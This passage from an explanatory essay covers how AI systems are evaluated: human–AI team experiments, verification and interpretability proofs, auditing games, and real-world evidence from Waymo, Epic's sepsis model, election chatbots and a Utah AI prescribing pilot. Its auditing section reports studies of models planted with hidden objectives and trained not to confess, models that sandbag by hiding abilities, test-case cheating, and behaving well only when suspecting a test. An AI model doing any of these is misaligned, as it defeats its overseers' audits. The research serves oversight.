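| … where people were better alone | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| … where the AI was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

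On average, people did better with AI than alone, but human–AI teams did worse than the better of the two working alone. Teams fell short of that better member on decisions, such as choosing a diagnosis from a list. They did significantly better on creative tasks than on decisions, but only 34 comparisons covered creative tasks, too few to rule out zero gain. Neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence made a significant difference across the experiments.

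One study in the collection shows how much a team's accuracy depends on the person. It used an AI that was 73% accurate on each of two tasks. People who were 81% accurate at classifying birds on their own reached 90% with the AI's help. At detecting fake hotel reviews, people were 55% accurate alone and 69% with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. If so, human oversight would be less reliable when the AI outperforms the person overseeing it.

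Most of the AI in those experiments was older than today's chatbots. In October 2026, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to search for papers, read them and extract the results. Its 420 papers hardly overlap with the earlier set, but the pattern was the same. Teams did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone (g = −0.35). The confidence interval for the second figure, −0.52 to −0.18, overlaps with the 2024 result, so it doesn't show that teams are getting worse.

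Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons in the new analysis measured the AI alone, so over 90% of them couldn't show whether the AI would have done better without the person. The analysis also includes only peer-reviewed experiments. Because peer review takes time, most of them probably used models weaker than those of late 2026. The human team checked the AI agents' work on only 30 papers at each stage.

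One result did change in the newer experiments, where teams gained more over people alone when the AI gave an explanation. This doesn't show that explanations help people catch mistakes. In the example with the stronger model, raising both a and b by 10 percentage points gains the team 1.5 scans because most of the model's objections are correct. The experiments with explanations may also have differed in other ways, and Vaccaro and colleagues describe this part of their 2026 analysis as exploratory.

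Dividing the work looks more promising. In the 2026 analysis, teams in which the person and the AI handled different parts of a task did better against both standards, although this too is a correlation. The result fits the example, because dividing the work spares people from having to choose between two complete answers and possibly picking the wrong one.

A person may need to stay in charge for legal or ethical reasons even when the AI alone would be more accurate. But a developer who offers human review as a safeguard should measure b, the share of the system's wrong answers that reviewers accept. A trial that reports only the team's accuracy can hide a high b if the system is rarely wrong.

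### Models that guess

Confidence scores were enough to make the human–AI teams work in the experiments by Bansal and colleagues, but the researchers had to correct the scores first. The network's own scores were a poor guide to how often it was right, so they adjusted them using cases with known answers. Chatbots usually give fluent answers without any such score, and the most useful warning is a response of "I don't know".

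Leading models differ widely in how often they do this. The testing firm Artificial Analysis reports in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026) that GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59% of the factual questions it could not answer correctly. Its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026) gives rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. The models ran at different effort settings, so small differences between these rates mean little.

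Suppose two models can each correctly answer 60 of 100 questions. The first guesses on 59% of the other 40 and gets about 24 wrong, so 28% of all its answers are wrong. The second guesses on only 4% of them and gets one or two wrong, or 2.6% of all its answers. Users of the second model can look up the 38 or so questions it left unanswered and mostly trust the answers it gave, while users of the first have to check all of its roughly 84 answers or accept that more than a quarter are wrong. If the guesses come with plausible explanations, people will probably accept even more of them.

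### Proofs of which inputs fix an answer

The automatic highlights in the review experiments came from LIME, a popular method that estimates which words most affected a network's output. An inspector who wants more than an estimate can ask for a formal explanation. This is a set of input features with a proof that, as long as they keep their values, no permitted change to the other features can alter the output.

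Take a simple rule that sends a patient for an urgent scan if

3 × (reduced consciousness) + 2 × (vomiting) + 1 × (over 65) ≥ 4

where each feature is 1 if present and 0 if not. A 40-year-old with reduced consciousness and vomiting scores 5. These two features fix the answer, because the score is at least 5 whatever the patient's age. Reduced consciousness alone doesn't, since the score could then be as low as 3. For a neural network, the features may be thousands of pixels, and a network verifier has to prove that no permitted change to the remaining pixels alters the answer.

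An explanation like this could show that a network reached its answer for a bad reason. If the pixels of a chest drain were enough to guarantee the answer "collapsed lung", an inspector would know that the network had recognised the treatment rather than the disease. But the proof doesn't distinguish good reasons from bad ones, and it covers only one image at a time.

Some formal explanations answer the opposite question. Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods*, consider a network that correctly recognises a stop sign. They want to know how close it is to one particularly dangerous mistake, reading the sign as a 60 km/h limit. Their method, ViTaX, works as follows:

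1. It ranks the pixels by how strongly they push the network from "stop" towards "60".
2. It lets the top half of the ranking change by a small amount, keeps the other pixels fixed, and asks a verifier whether "stop" must still score higher than "60".
3. If the proof succeeds, it tries a longer part of the ranking, and if not, a shorter one, until it finds the longest part for which the proof succeeds.

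Each step halves the remaining possibilities, so an image with 3,072 values needs only about 12 proofs. The result is a guarantee such as "even if these pixels change slightly, the network still scores 'stop' above '60'". It covers a mistake that somebody had good reason to check for. It doesn't rule out that the network classifies the sign as "no passing", or that changes to other pixels cause the dangerous mistake of classifying it as "60". Wang and colleagues tested the method on small image networks, including one that recognizes handwritten digits.

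### Whether an explanation is faithful

Other researchers try to explain a particular behaviour of a network by finding a circuit, a small set of components that seems to produce it. They test the circuit by switching off everything else and running the network, usually on a sample of inputs. The explanation is faithful if the circuit's output stays close to that of the whole network.

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested how reliable such checks are. They joined each circuit to a copy of the full network, fed both the same input, and used a verifier to bound the difference between their outputs over a whole region of nearby inputs. They also found new circuits with this test by removing one component at a time and leaving it out only if the proof still succeeded.

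| Images | Sampled circuits that stayed faithful | Time to find one by sampling | Time to find one with proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 46.5% | 0.23 seconds | 50 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 27.6% | 0.11 seconds | 17 minutes |
| Handwritten digits | 19.2% | 0.31 seconds | 10 minutes |
| Taxiing aircraft | 9.5% | 0.01 seconds | 3 minutes |

More than half of the circuits found by sampling failed close to the inputs that had seemed to support them. All the circuits found with proofs held, and most were only slightly larger. However, the networks were small, and the proofs cover only regions around chosen images.

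Even a circuit that matches the network perfectly may not be the only possible explanation. Hadad and colleagues give a toy network with six components whose combined output always equals its second input. One component alone reproduces this output exactly, and so does a pair of other components. An inspector who found either circuit could correctly describe what the network does, but couldn't tell from that circuit alone how the network does it.

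Language models are harder still to verify. In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) proved several properties of a circuit that chooses between a single and a double closing quotation mark in a model the size of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. The circuit has only three connections and gives the right answer on all 1,280 prompts in a fixed list. But Somani could not prove this for the model as trained, and had to remove one type of component throughout the network, replace learned parts of the circuit with short programs, and retrain the connections to those programs. For a similar task with brackets, no circuit with fewer than all 144 of the model's attention heads was exactly right. Because of these changes to the model, the proof is sound evidence about the rebuilt version on those prompts but weak evidence about the original.

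### Compact proofs

A guarantee about a whole network needs to cover every input, not just a region or a list of them. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) asked whether understanding how a network works makes the proof of such a guarantee shorter. They trained 151 tiny transformers, the type of network used in language models, to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63.

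Running the network on all 64^4 (about 16.8 million) possible inputs proves its exact accuracy, which averaged 99.92%, but this is impossible for anything much larger. The researchers then worked out how the network chooses its answer. It gives each number a weight, called attention, which grows by a factor of about 3.4 with each step up in size. It then copies the number with the most attention.

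This knowledge removes most of the cases. The network combines the numbers as a weighted average, so a mixture of smaller numbers never does more harm than repeating the most distracting one. For the input 5, 20, 63, 40, the proof can check versions such as 5, 5, 63, 40 and 20, 20, 63, 40. If the network answers 63 on all of these, it must also answer 63 on the original. Many inputs share the same simplified versions, so the proof needs far fewer checks.

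| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Use some of the mechanism | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use nearly all of it | 2 million | 70.2% |

The shorter proofs establish less because the explanation isn't perfectly faithful. Attention depends mostly on the size of each number, but small leftovers in the network don't fit that description. The proof has to assume the worst case for these leftovers, though in practice they mostly cancel out. Gross and colleagues found that proofs of the same length gave tighter bounds for networks that fitted the explanation better. The method can therefore measure how good an explanation is, which most interpretability research has no exact way to do.

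It is less impressive as a source of guarantees. A proof of 95.3% accuracy leaves nearly 790,000 inputs on which the network might fail. Testing 10,000 random inputs would typically show, with 95% confidence, that accuracy is above 99.8%. That takes about 80 billion operations, far more than the compact proof but less than a thousandth of the number needed to run every input. Only the compact proof is certain, but both methods describe average accuracy, and neither would reveal which inputs fail.

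Leftovers also grow from layer to layer. *Interactions between crosscoder features* gives a general bound of this form:

error after a layer ≤ K × (error after the previous layer) + new error

where K is the most by which the layer can magnify a difference. If K is 2 and each layer adds an error of 0.01, the bound after 12 layers is 0.01 × (2^12 − 1), or about 41. The real error may be tiny, but nobody can prove it without understanding why the errors don't build up.

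*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) tries to automate such proofs. A crosscoder is a second network that breaks down the activity of many layers into a shared list of features, which a general procedure then turns into a proof. On language models that write simple children's stories, the procedure gives useful bounds for a single layer of one type, but for the full model the errors are so large that the bound is useless. So far, understanding a network's mechanism has produced guarantees about whole networks only for toy models.

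### Auditing games

Inspectors can search a large model for flaws, but they cannot prove that there are none. In an auditing game, one team plants a flaw in a model and another tries to find it without knowing what it is. Because the organisers know what the flaw is, they can measure how good the auditors and their tools are.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) mentions an early game in which three of four human teams discovered a model's hidden objective. People can't play the same game again once they know the answer, so AuditBench uses an AI agent as the auditor. It has 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering every user or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers also trained the models not to confess. After each investigation the agent makes ten guesses, and it succeeds if any describes the planted behaviour.

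With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of its attempts. The best tool raised this to 58%. It has another AI write many varied openings for the model to continue, and needs no access to the network's internals. Tools that read or alter the internals did worse. On models that had learned their flaw from documents about it and had the weaker of two kinds of training against confession, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger kind, they lowered it by almost 4 percentage points.

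Part of the problem was that the agent couldn't use what the tools found. One model had learned to cheat on programming problems by writing code for particular test cases. A tool that reads internal features gave the agent a good clue by picking out the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. Better auditors may close this gap, since the study used Claude Haiku 4.5, which is far from the strongest model available in late 2026.

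These success rates determine how reassuring a clean audit is. Suppose an inspector thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a certain kind of flaw, and uses an audit that finds such flaws 58% of the time and never raises a false alarm. If the audit finds nothing, the chance drops to about 4.5%. On the hardest group of models in AuditBench, the average success rate was 22.2%, so a clean audit would lower the chance only to 8%. Real audits also raise false alarms, which AuditBench is not designed to measure because every model in it has a planted flaw.

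*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game at the UK AI Security Institute that did include innocent models. A team of three or four people audited five models, two of which hid some of their abilities in tests. The auditors classified only one of the five correctly, missing one of the guilty models and accusing all three innocent ones. When allowed to retrain the models, they found the guilty one they had missed but still got only two of five right, while coin tosses would average two and a half. An opposing team had built the models to mislead the auditors, so accidental flaws might be easier to find. Taylor and colleagues point out that ten models, including five from a practice round, and one team of auditors are too few to estimate any rates.

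### Behaviour that nobody planted

Success at finding planted flaws may not carry over to flaws that arise on their own. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected thousands of odd behaviours from models' replies to real users and investigated each with small experiments. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 described a short piece of code that picks a random number. It said the inputs 10 and 2 give numbers from 2 to 9, but they actually give 2 to 11. The inputs' misleading names, "max" and "min", caused the error. Gemma made it in 26 of 30 attempts with those names, but in only one of 30 after the researchers renamed the inputs "a" and "b".

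The researchers then used cases like this to test three tools that read a model's internal activity, all of which had helped in auditing games. An AI agent had to predict whether a given change to the prompt would change the model's behaviour. It did no better with any of the tools than by reading the conversation alone. The result was the same for agents from three companies, and after an overnight attempt to improve how the agent used the tools.

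A planted flaw often shows up as something out of place, such as a secret word that appears in the model's internal activity although nobody has mentioned it. The cause of a natural error is usually visible in the prompt, but the inspector lacks the link between that cause and the error. One of the tools, which describes internal activity in ordinary language, stated such a link for only 0.6% of the changes that altered the behaviour.

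Asking a model about itself doesn't make its behaviour easier to explain either. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their own answers, and they became much better at it. But a different model trained on the same data predicted those effects just as well. The models had learned facts about their behaviour that an outsider could also learn, and they showed no sign of examining their own internals.

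None of this matters much when an inspector can run the experiment. Renaming two inputs is cheap, and a full investigation costs a dollar or two. The tools would be most valuable for questions that no change to the prompt can settle, such as whether a model behaved well only because it suspected, without saying so, that it was being tested. Karvonen and colleagues tested only tools that read activity without altering it, and better tools may be developed. Until then, their result is a reason to be cautious about the internal readings that linked Mythos 5.2's suspicion of being tested to particular choices.

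## Evidence from AI systems in use

Once people use a system for its real job, evidence also comes from situations that no experimenter or auditor arranged, such as a cyclist running a red light or a nurse too busy to read an alert. Records of use also cover consequences. A test can show that a network misses some bleeds, but finding out whether those patients came to harm requires the hospital's records.

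These records lack the control that makes experiments convincing. The quantity that matters is

effect of the system = harm with the system − harm to the same people without it

and the records contain only the first term. Analysts estimate the second from other people, other places or earlier years, so any other difference between the groups gets mixed into the result. Many failures never enter a record, because a driver doesn't report a scraped bumper or a patient gives up on a cream without telling anyone. Suppliers also update software while the data come in, so a year of records may describe several different systems.

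### Driverless cars and human drivers

The driverless taxi company Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. A peer-reviewed study, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), covers 56.7 million of those miles. It sorts crashes into eleven types and compares Waymo's rates with human benchmarks based on police-reported crashes and state figures for how far people drive. According to a summary in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), the largest reduction was in crashes between vehicles at intersections. Single-vehicle crashes with a reported injury were also significantly less common.

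The human benchmark is the weak point of any such comparison. US rules require companies to report their driverless cars' crashes, but many human drivers don't report minor crashes to the police. If the police learn of only 60 in every 100 human crashes, a driverless car that is exactly as safe as a human driver will appear to crash 67% more often. Analysts therefore scale up the human figure, but they can overcorrect. If the police learn of 80 in 100 and the analyst assumes 60, the same car will appear 25% safer than a human driver. The problem is smaller for crashes with injuries because people are more likely to report them.

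Other studies have used different outcomes and baselines. The first two rows below come from a 2024 study by Kusano and colleagues. The others come from an analysis of insurance claims summarised in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026).

| Outcome | Waymo miles | Human baseline | Waymo's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes with a reported injury | 7.1 million | Adjusted crash statistics | 80% lower |
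| Crashes reported to the police | 7.1 million | Adjusted crash statistics | 55% lower |
| Property damage claims | 25.3 million | All drivers | 88% lower |
| Bodily injury claims | 25.3 million | All drivers | 92% lower |
| Property damage claims | 25.3 million | Drivers of recent cars | 86% lower |
| Bodily injury claims | 25.3 million | Drivers of recent cars | 90% lower |

The rows differ partly because they count different things. The claims are third-party liability claims, which depend on who was to blame, while the crash counts include cases where another driver ran into a Waymo. The last four rows also show that the choice of baseline matters. Waymo's injury claim rate is 92% below that of drivers in general and 90% below that of drivers of recent cars with modern safety systems, which implies that the second group has about 20% fewer injury claims than the first. Waymo's advantage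 is large against either baseline, but a company whose rate was 15% below that of drivers in general would have a higher rate than drivers of recent cars.

Waymo's own staff produced much of this research. A later independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund, found 68% fewer crashes than for human drivers, according to TechSpot. In Austin, however, Waymo's crash rate was slightly higher than the human rate, probably because Waymo had driven few miles there and was still testing. The Austin figure is therefore weak evidence of a real problem there, but it is a reason not to apply an average from older cities to a new one. Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area account for 89% of Waymo's miles through June 2026, and Atlanta for 3%, so Waymo's cars could do badly in Atlanta with hardly any effect on the total.

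Deaths are still too rare to show whether Waymo's cars have a lower death rate than human drivers. Human driving in the United States leads to roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, so less than one death would be expected in 56.7 million average miles. Even if nobody had died in Waymo's 271.3 million miles, the 3/n rule would only rule out rates above about 1.1 per 100 million, barely below the human average. Using the same rule to show that the cars' death rate is no more than a fifth of the human average would take 1.25 billion miles without a death. The national average also includes rural highways, which differ greatly from the city streets where Waymo drives most of its miles.

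One company's good safety record doesn't show that another company's cars are safe. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared the crash rates of driverless cars in San Francisco with those of human ride-hail drivers. Waymo's cars had a lower crash rate than the human drivers, and Cruise's had a much higher one. At the time, each company's cars had driven only about a million miles or less without a driver.

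Such comparisons are impossible for companies that don't publish their mileage, because US rules require them to report only crashes. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* instead compares the mix of crash types, which doesn't require mileage. Suppose 40 of every 100 human crashes happen at intersections. If a driverless car has 80% fewer of those and 50% fewer of all others over the same distance, it has 8 intersection crashes and 30 others, so the intersection share falls from 40% to 21%. But the share would also be 21% if the car had as many intersection crashes as humans and 2.5 times as many others. The mix can therefore indicate where a system is relatively weak, but it can't establish that the system is safe.

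Whether the cars are fit for purpose depends on who is deciding. A passenger choosing between a Waymo and an Uber needs to know how the cars compare with ride-hail drivers. A city council also has to consider pedestrians and cyclists, who never chose to share the road with a driverless car, and the effects of taxis that stop in the wrong place. A stalled taxi that blocks an ambulance may cause serious harm that crash counts don't include.

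### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 the software company Epic Systems released a model that scores hospital patients' risk of sepsis, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Andrew Wong and colleagues tested it in 2021 with data from outside the company and found that it performed poorly. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) tested it in two county emergency departments.

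These studies usually report the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that AUROCs ranged from 0.47 to 0.83 in outside tests of Epic's first model.

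One suspected cause was that the model used antibiotic orders to predict sepsis. Doctors who order antibiotics already suspect an infection, so the model's predictions partly reflected the doctors' own suspicions. Epic's second version, released in 2022, addressed this and let each hospital adjust the model to its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems, starting as soon as each one switched it on. They set the alert threshold at each site so that the model caught 60% of the sepsis cases in the analysis.

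| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed for an alert | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who developed sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the analysis | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |
| All sepsis cases caught, at most | 42% | 51% | 54% | 48% |

The new version did better than the old one everywhere. The old one's AUROC on the same visits ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. The new version's results roughly matched or exceeded the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic reported, while many outside tests of the first version fell short of Epic's figures.

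The fourth row comes from a limit on what the model can do. Epic advises against using its scores during a patient's first hour if a blood count isn't back yet, so the study left out patients who developed sepsis in that hour before a blood count was back. The last row counts those patients as missed. At Michigan, for example, this gives 60% × 69.9% = 42%. A hospital that wants to know what share of its sepsis patients will get an early warning needs this figure rather than the 60%.

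A hospital can't copy its neighbour's alert settings. A score of 14 was enough for an alert at Michigan, compared with 37 at Emory, and using Emory's threshold at Michigan would miss many more cases. Wong and colleagues think differences between patients partly explain the differences between sites. The model did better where more of the sepsis began before admission, and worse at the two sites made up only of large specialist centres, whose patients tend to be sicker and have more complex conditions. The study covers only the four locally adjusted versions, so it gives little evidence of how the model would perform at other hospitals.

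The model's apparent accuracy also depends on what counts as one case. It calculates a new score every 15 minutes, and the median patient at Michigan had 93 scores. When each patient counts as one case, 13% of those flagged developed sepsis at some point in their stay. But a nurse needs to know whether a patient is likely to develop sepsis soon. At Michigan, only one in 69 scores above the threshold came within four hours of sepsis, and at Emory one in 24. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours greatly reduced the number of alerts but couldn't make them more accurate.

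Using the model can also change the data that researchers later use to judge it. The study counted a case as sepsis only if hospital records showed that staff had taken cultures and given antibiotics. An alert may prompt a doctor to order both, so a patient who is ill for another reason may count as a sepsis case that the model predicted. A patient whose sepsis nobody noticed or treated doesn't count. The comparison between versions has a related problem, because staff saw only the new version's alerts while the old one ran silently. Wong and colleagues found that recorded sepsis rates stayed close to their earlier levels, which suggests that the alerts' effect on the records was small.

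A useful model has to warn staff about patients they haven't already recognised as ill. When the study compared the model with the first sign that clinicians suspected sepsis, such as an order for antibiotics, the model's AUROC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. In the cases it caught, the median warning came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before that sign. This is encouraging, but the study did not measure whether fewer patients died. Any benefit also has to be weighed against harms, including delays for other patients while a nurse deals with false alarms. Measuring the effect on deaths would require a comparison group, such as wards that get the alerts later than others.

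A product can stay in use despite bad results. In August 2025, four years after the first critical study by Wong and colleagues, more than 100 health care organisations were still using Epic's original model.

### Chatbots on how to vote

Election questions are a hard test for a chatbot because the right answer depends on the voter's address and the date, and a correction after polling day comes too late. Before the US midterms of November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned an audit of seven AI products: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two Google search features. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports that the audit covered 151,872 answers to common voter questions across 63 closely fought races.

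In the October data, 13.9% of the answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), which summarises reporting by the US broadcaster NPR, adds that 5.9% of answers had errors that could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline or going to vote on the wrong day. Claude's answers were wrong or outdated one time in three, Copilot's one in four and ChatGPT's one in ten. If all seven products answered equally many of these questions, the other four averaged about 7%. Most people use one or two chatbots, so hardly anybody would encounter errors at the overall rate.

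Anthropic, which makes Claude, objected that part of the test used its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. NPR reported this in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (November 2026), along with the nonprofit's reply that it got comparable results on the web interface. The question is fair because the company's instructions, web search and links to official election sites can all change an answer and may differ between the two interfaces. If the results were comparable, though, the missing safeguards can't explain most of Claude's errors. Asking both interfaces the same questions on the same days and publishing both error rates would show how much the choice of interface matters.

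The developer interface itself also matters, because other companies use it to build products. A voter who asks Claude through a local newspaper's app may get the version without the safeguards. The audit should report a separate error rate for this use, since neither rate can substitute for the other.

Other tests found serious errors too, but used different standards. Nix (2026), in *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help*, reported on a study in which nearly a third of chatbots' voting answers were incomplete or outdated. An incomplete answer may contain no mistake, so this result doesn't show that chatbots improved between September and October. For *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* in the Washington Post, Schaul and Duncan (2026) had six chatbots produce more than 3,000 guides for addresses in every US county. The chatbots failed to give the address's congressional district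 48% of the time, and for one Missouri address ChatGPT listed a Senate race that did not exist.

Many of those errors came from websites with false information, which seemed to be partly AI-generated. Such errors are not independent, because one bad page can lead several chatbots to give thousands of people the same wrong date. That could do more damage in a close local race than the same number of unrelated mistakes spread across the country.

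All these tests used products that people use, but the questions came from researchers. They don't show what real voters asked, whether those voters checked the answers elsewhere or whether anyone lost a vote. They also don't compare chatbots with the alternatives. A voter who doesn't ask a chatbot may look at the county's website, which is probably right, or ask a friend, who may be wrong. A chatbot that gets one answer in ten wrong is clearly worse for someone who would otherwise have read the official page, but it might be an improvement for someone who would not have looked anything up.

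### AI prescriptions for acne in Utah

Utah is trying to collect evidence while use grows. On 5 October 2026, Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in which an AI system prescribes acne treatments to adults. Patients answer questions and scan their face with a phone. The system can choose only from pre-approved topical treatments, and ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that the system doesn't handle severe acne.

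Physicians check less as the number of patients grows. The table follows the company's plan as quoted in ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026). Its last column applies the 3/n rule at 95% confidence.

| Stage | Patients | What physicians check | Serious error rate, if none so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Two approve every prescription before it goes out | Below about 3% |
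| 2 | Up to 500 | One reviews every case afterwards | Below about 0.6% |
| 3 | Everyone after that | A 10% sample each month, plus every escalation or side effect | Depends on what the sample catches |

An upper limit of 3% is a weak guarantee. If the true rate were 1%, there would still be a 37% chance of no serious errors in the first 100 patients. By then the physicians would have stopped checking each prescription before it takes effect. Even a limit of 0.6% would allow up to 60 serious errors among 10,000 patients. The limits also apply only to the mix of patients in the pilot. The system may read photographs of dark skin less well, and if 20 of the first 100 patients have dark skin, finding no serious errors among them rules out only rates above 14% for that group.

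The definition of an error matters as much as the number of patients. In the first stage, physicians can stop a bad prescription, so the absence of harm partly reflects their work. The useful measure in that stage is the number of seriously wrong prescriptions, including those that physicians stopped. The first two stages last at least four and eight weeks respectively, and some harm may take longer to appear.

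Before moving to the next stage, the company must show 95% agreement with physicians and no serious adverse events, and get written approval from the state. The agreement target is a noisy test with only 100 patients. A system that physicians agree with 96% of the time would fail it about one time in five, and a system with 92% agreement would pass it 18% of the time. Physicians may also agree with recommendations that are wrong, because those who see the AI's recommendation first may accept it too readily, as people often did in the experiments on human–AI teams. The company claims agreement above 96% in earlier real-world cases, and its chief medical adviser told KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* that it had tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand. Those cases could support much tighter limits than the first 100 patients if the company published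 how it chose and judged them.

Acne is a sensible place to start because most mistakes do little damage. The company compares its service with long waits for a dermatologist or no treatment, which is a realistic comparison for many patients. But the pilot has no control group, so if a patient's skin is better after two months, nobody can tell whether it would have improved anyway, or improved faster with a dermatologist. The patients most at risk are those whose rash is not acne and who might have got the right diagnosis in a clinic.

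An earlier Utah pilot, in which an AI from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions, set its limits by type of drug. Physicians check the first 250 renewals in each class and then about 10%, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. In any class, 250 renewals without a serious error put the serious-error rate below 1.2%, and checking each class separately prevents a good record in one from obscuring a bad record in another. Eleven of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board sent a letter of concern about the pilot, which the Utah Department of Commerce answered in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). For the acne pilot, officials included board members in the planning.

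### Monitoring after release

The third stage in Utah has no planned end within the pilot year, so its safety depends on whether routine checks would catch a system that gets worse. These checks require a log that records, for each case, the input, the software version, its output, what the user did with that output and, later, what happened to the person. Linking a cluster of failures to an update requires the version number. A hospital also needs the record of what the user did to tell whether a sepsis case was missed because the model gave no alert or because staff ignored one.

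Outcomes become known late, and sometimes only through the people a system has failed. Nolla Health asks its patients to check in every week and reports to the state every month. The state's AI policy director told KSL that the reports include "any outcomes they've observed", so a patient who deletes the app may appear to have no complaint. Calling a random sample of former patients would help, because it doesn't depend on anyone reporting a problem.

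A hospital can also track signs that are available immediately, such as the number of alerts per day and the share of patients without a blood count in the first hour. A sudden change in either gives staff a reason to investigate before the outcomes are known, though it doesn't prove that the model is failing.

Someone also has to decide in advance which results trigger a review. Suppose physicians check 100 of the AI's prescriptions a month and normally disagree with 4%. Chance alone will produce some months with six or seven disagreements. If the company investigates whenever there are nine or more, it will have a false alarm in about 2% of months. But if the true disagreement rate doubles to 8%, only 41% of months will reach nine, so the company will take about two and a half months on average to notice. A lower threshold would catch the change sooner but waste more of the physicians'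 time on false alarms. A single serious error should be enough to trigger a review.

Sampling is a poor way to find rare errors. If ten of 1,000 monthly prescriptions are seriously wrong, a 10% sample misses all ten about 35% of the time. The Utah plan therefore also has a physician review every side effect and every case the AI escalates. These reviews help with errors that cause visible problems, but they don't cover an undertreated patient who simply stays unwell.

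When a system is updated, evidence about the old version doesn't automatically apply to the new one. Waymo's cars drove about 92 million miles in the first half of 2026 in the four areas where they had driven 170.7 million by the end of 2025, so about a third of the record there comes from those six months. Unless Waymo publishes crashes by software version, outsiders can't separate the latest version's record from those of earlier ones. Microsoft told NPR that it had improved Copilot's election answers. If it has, the audit's figure for Copilot describes an earlier version of the product.

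Starting the count again from zero after every update would make long records impossible. A supplier can avoid this, in part, by running the new version on logged cases and comparing its answers with the old ones. The new version can be wrong only where the old one was wrong or where the two differ, so

new error rate ≤ old error rate + share of cases where the answers differ

If the old rate is below 0.6%, the answers differ in 1% of cases, and the logged cases are typical of future ones, then the new rate is below about 1.6%. That is a much weaker limit, but physicians can tighten it by reviewing only the cases where the answer changed. This works for a prescription or a risk score but not for a car, because when new software brakes half a second earlier, other drivers react and the rest of the recorded trip no longer applies.

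Hospitals can also run a new model silently beside the old one on live patients. Wong and colleagues did the reverse with Epic's two versions, running the old one silently beside the new one. They would have preferred to test both silently, but the hospitals relied on the alerts for patient care. Once staff depend on a system, switching it off to measure its effect has drawbacks too, so the best time to arrange a comparison group is before release.

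The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) gives the state some control over changes by letting Nolla Health alter its methods and safety protocol only with written approval signed by all parties. If a new model counts as such a change, the state could send the company back to the first stage, where physicians approve every prescription.

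## Assurance cases, standards and outside review

An assurance case combines different pieces of evidence into one argument that a system is acceptable for a stated use. A hospital considering the head-scan software, for example, may have a proof about the program that reads image files, a test on 800 past scans, a short trial with its own radiologists and records from other hospitals. None of these is enough on its own to decide whether to switch the software on. Engineers usually call an assurance case about safety a safety case. Britain has required one for every offshore oil and gas installation since the early 1990s, after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people.

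### A small case for the hospital

An assurance case has a top claim, an argument that breaks it down into smaller claims, and evidence for each of those. A good one also lists the doubts that could defeat it, which engineers call defeaters. A claim may be false, for instance if there is a type of bleed that the network always misses. The evidence may be wrong, for instance if somebody mislabelled the test scans. Or the evidence may be right but not support the claim, since good results on last year's scanner don't establish good results on this year's.

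Suppose the top claim is that, for the next 12 months, version 4.2 of the software can safely reorder the head scans of adults in this hospital's emergency department, provided a radiologist still reads every scan. The evidence below is invented.

| Smaller claim | Evidence | Doubt |
|---|---|---|
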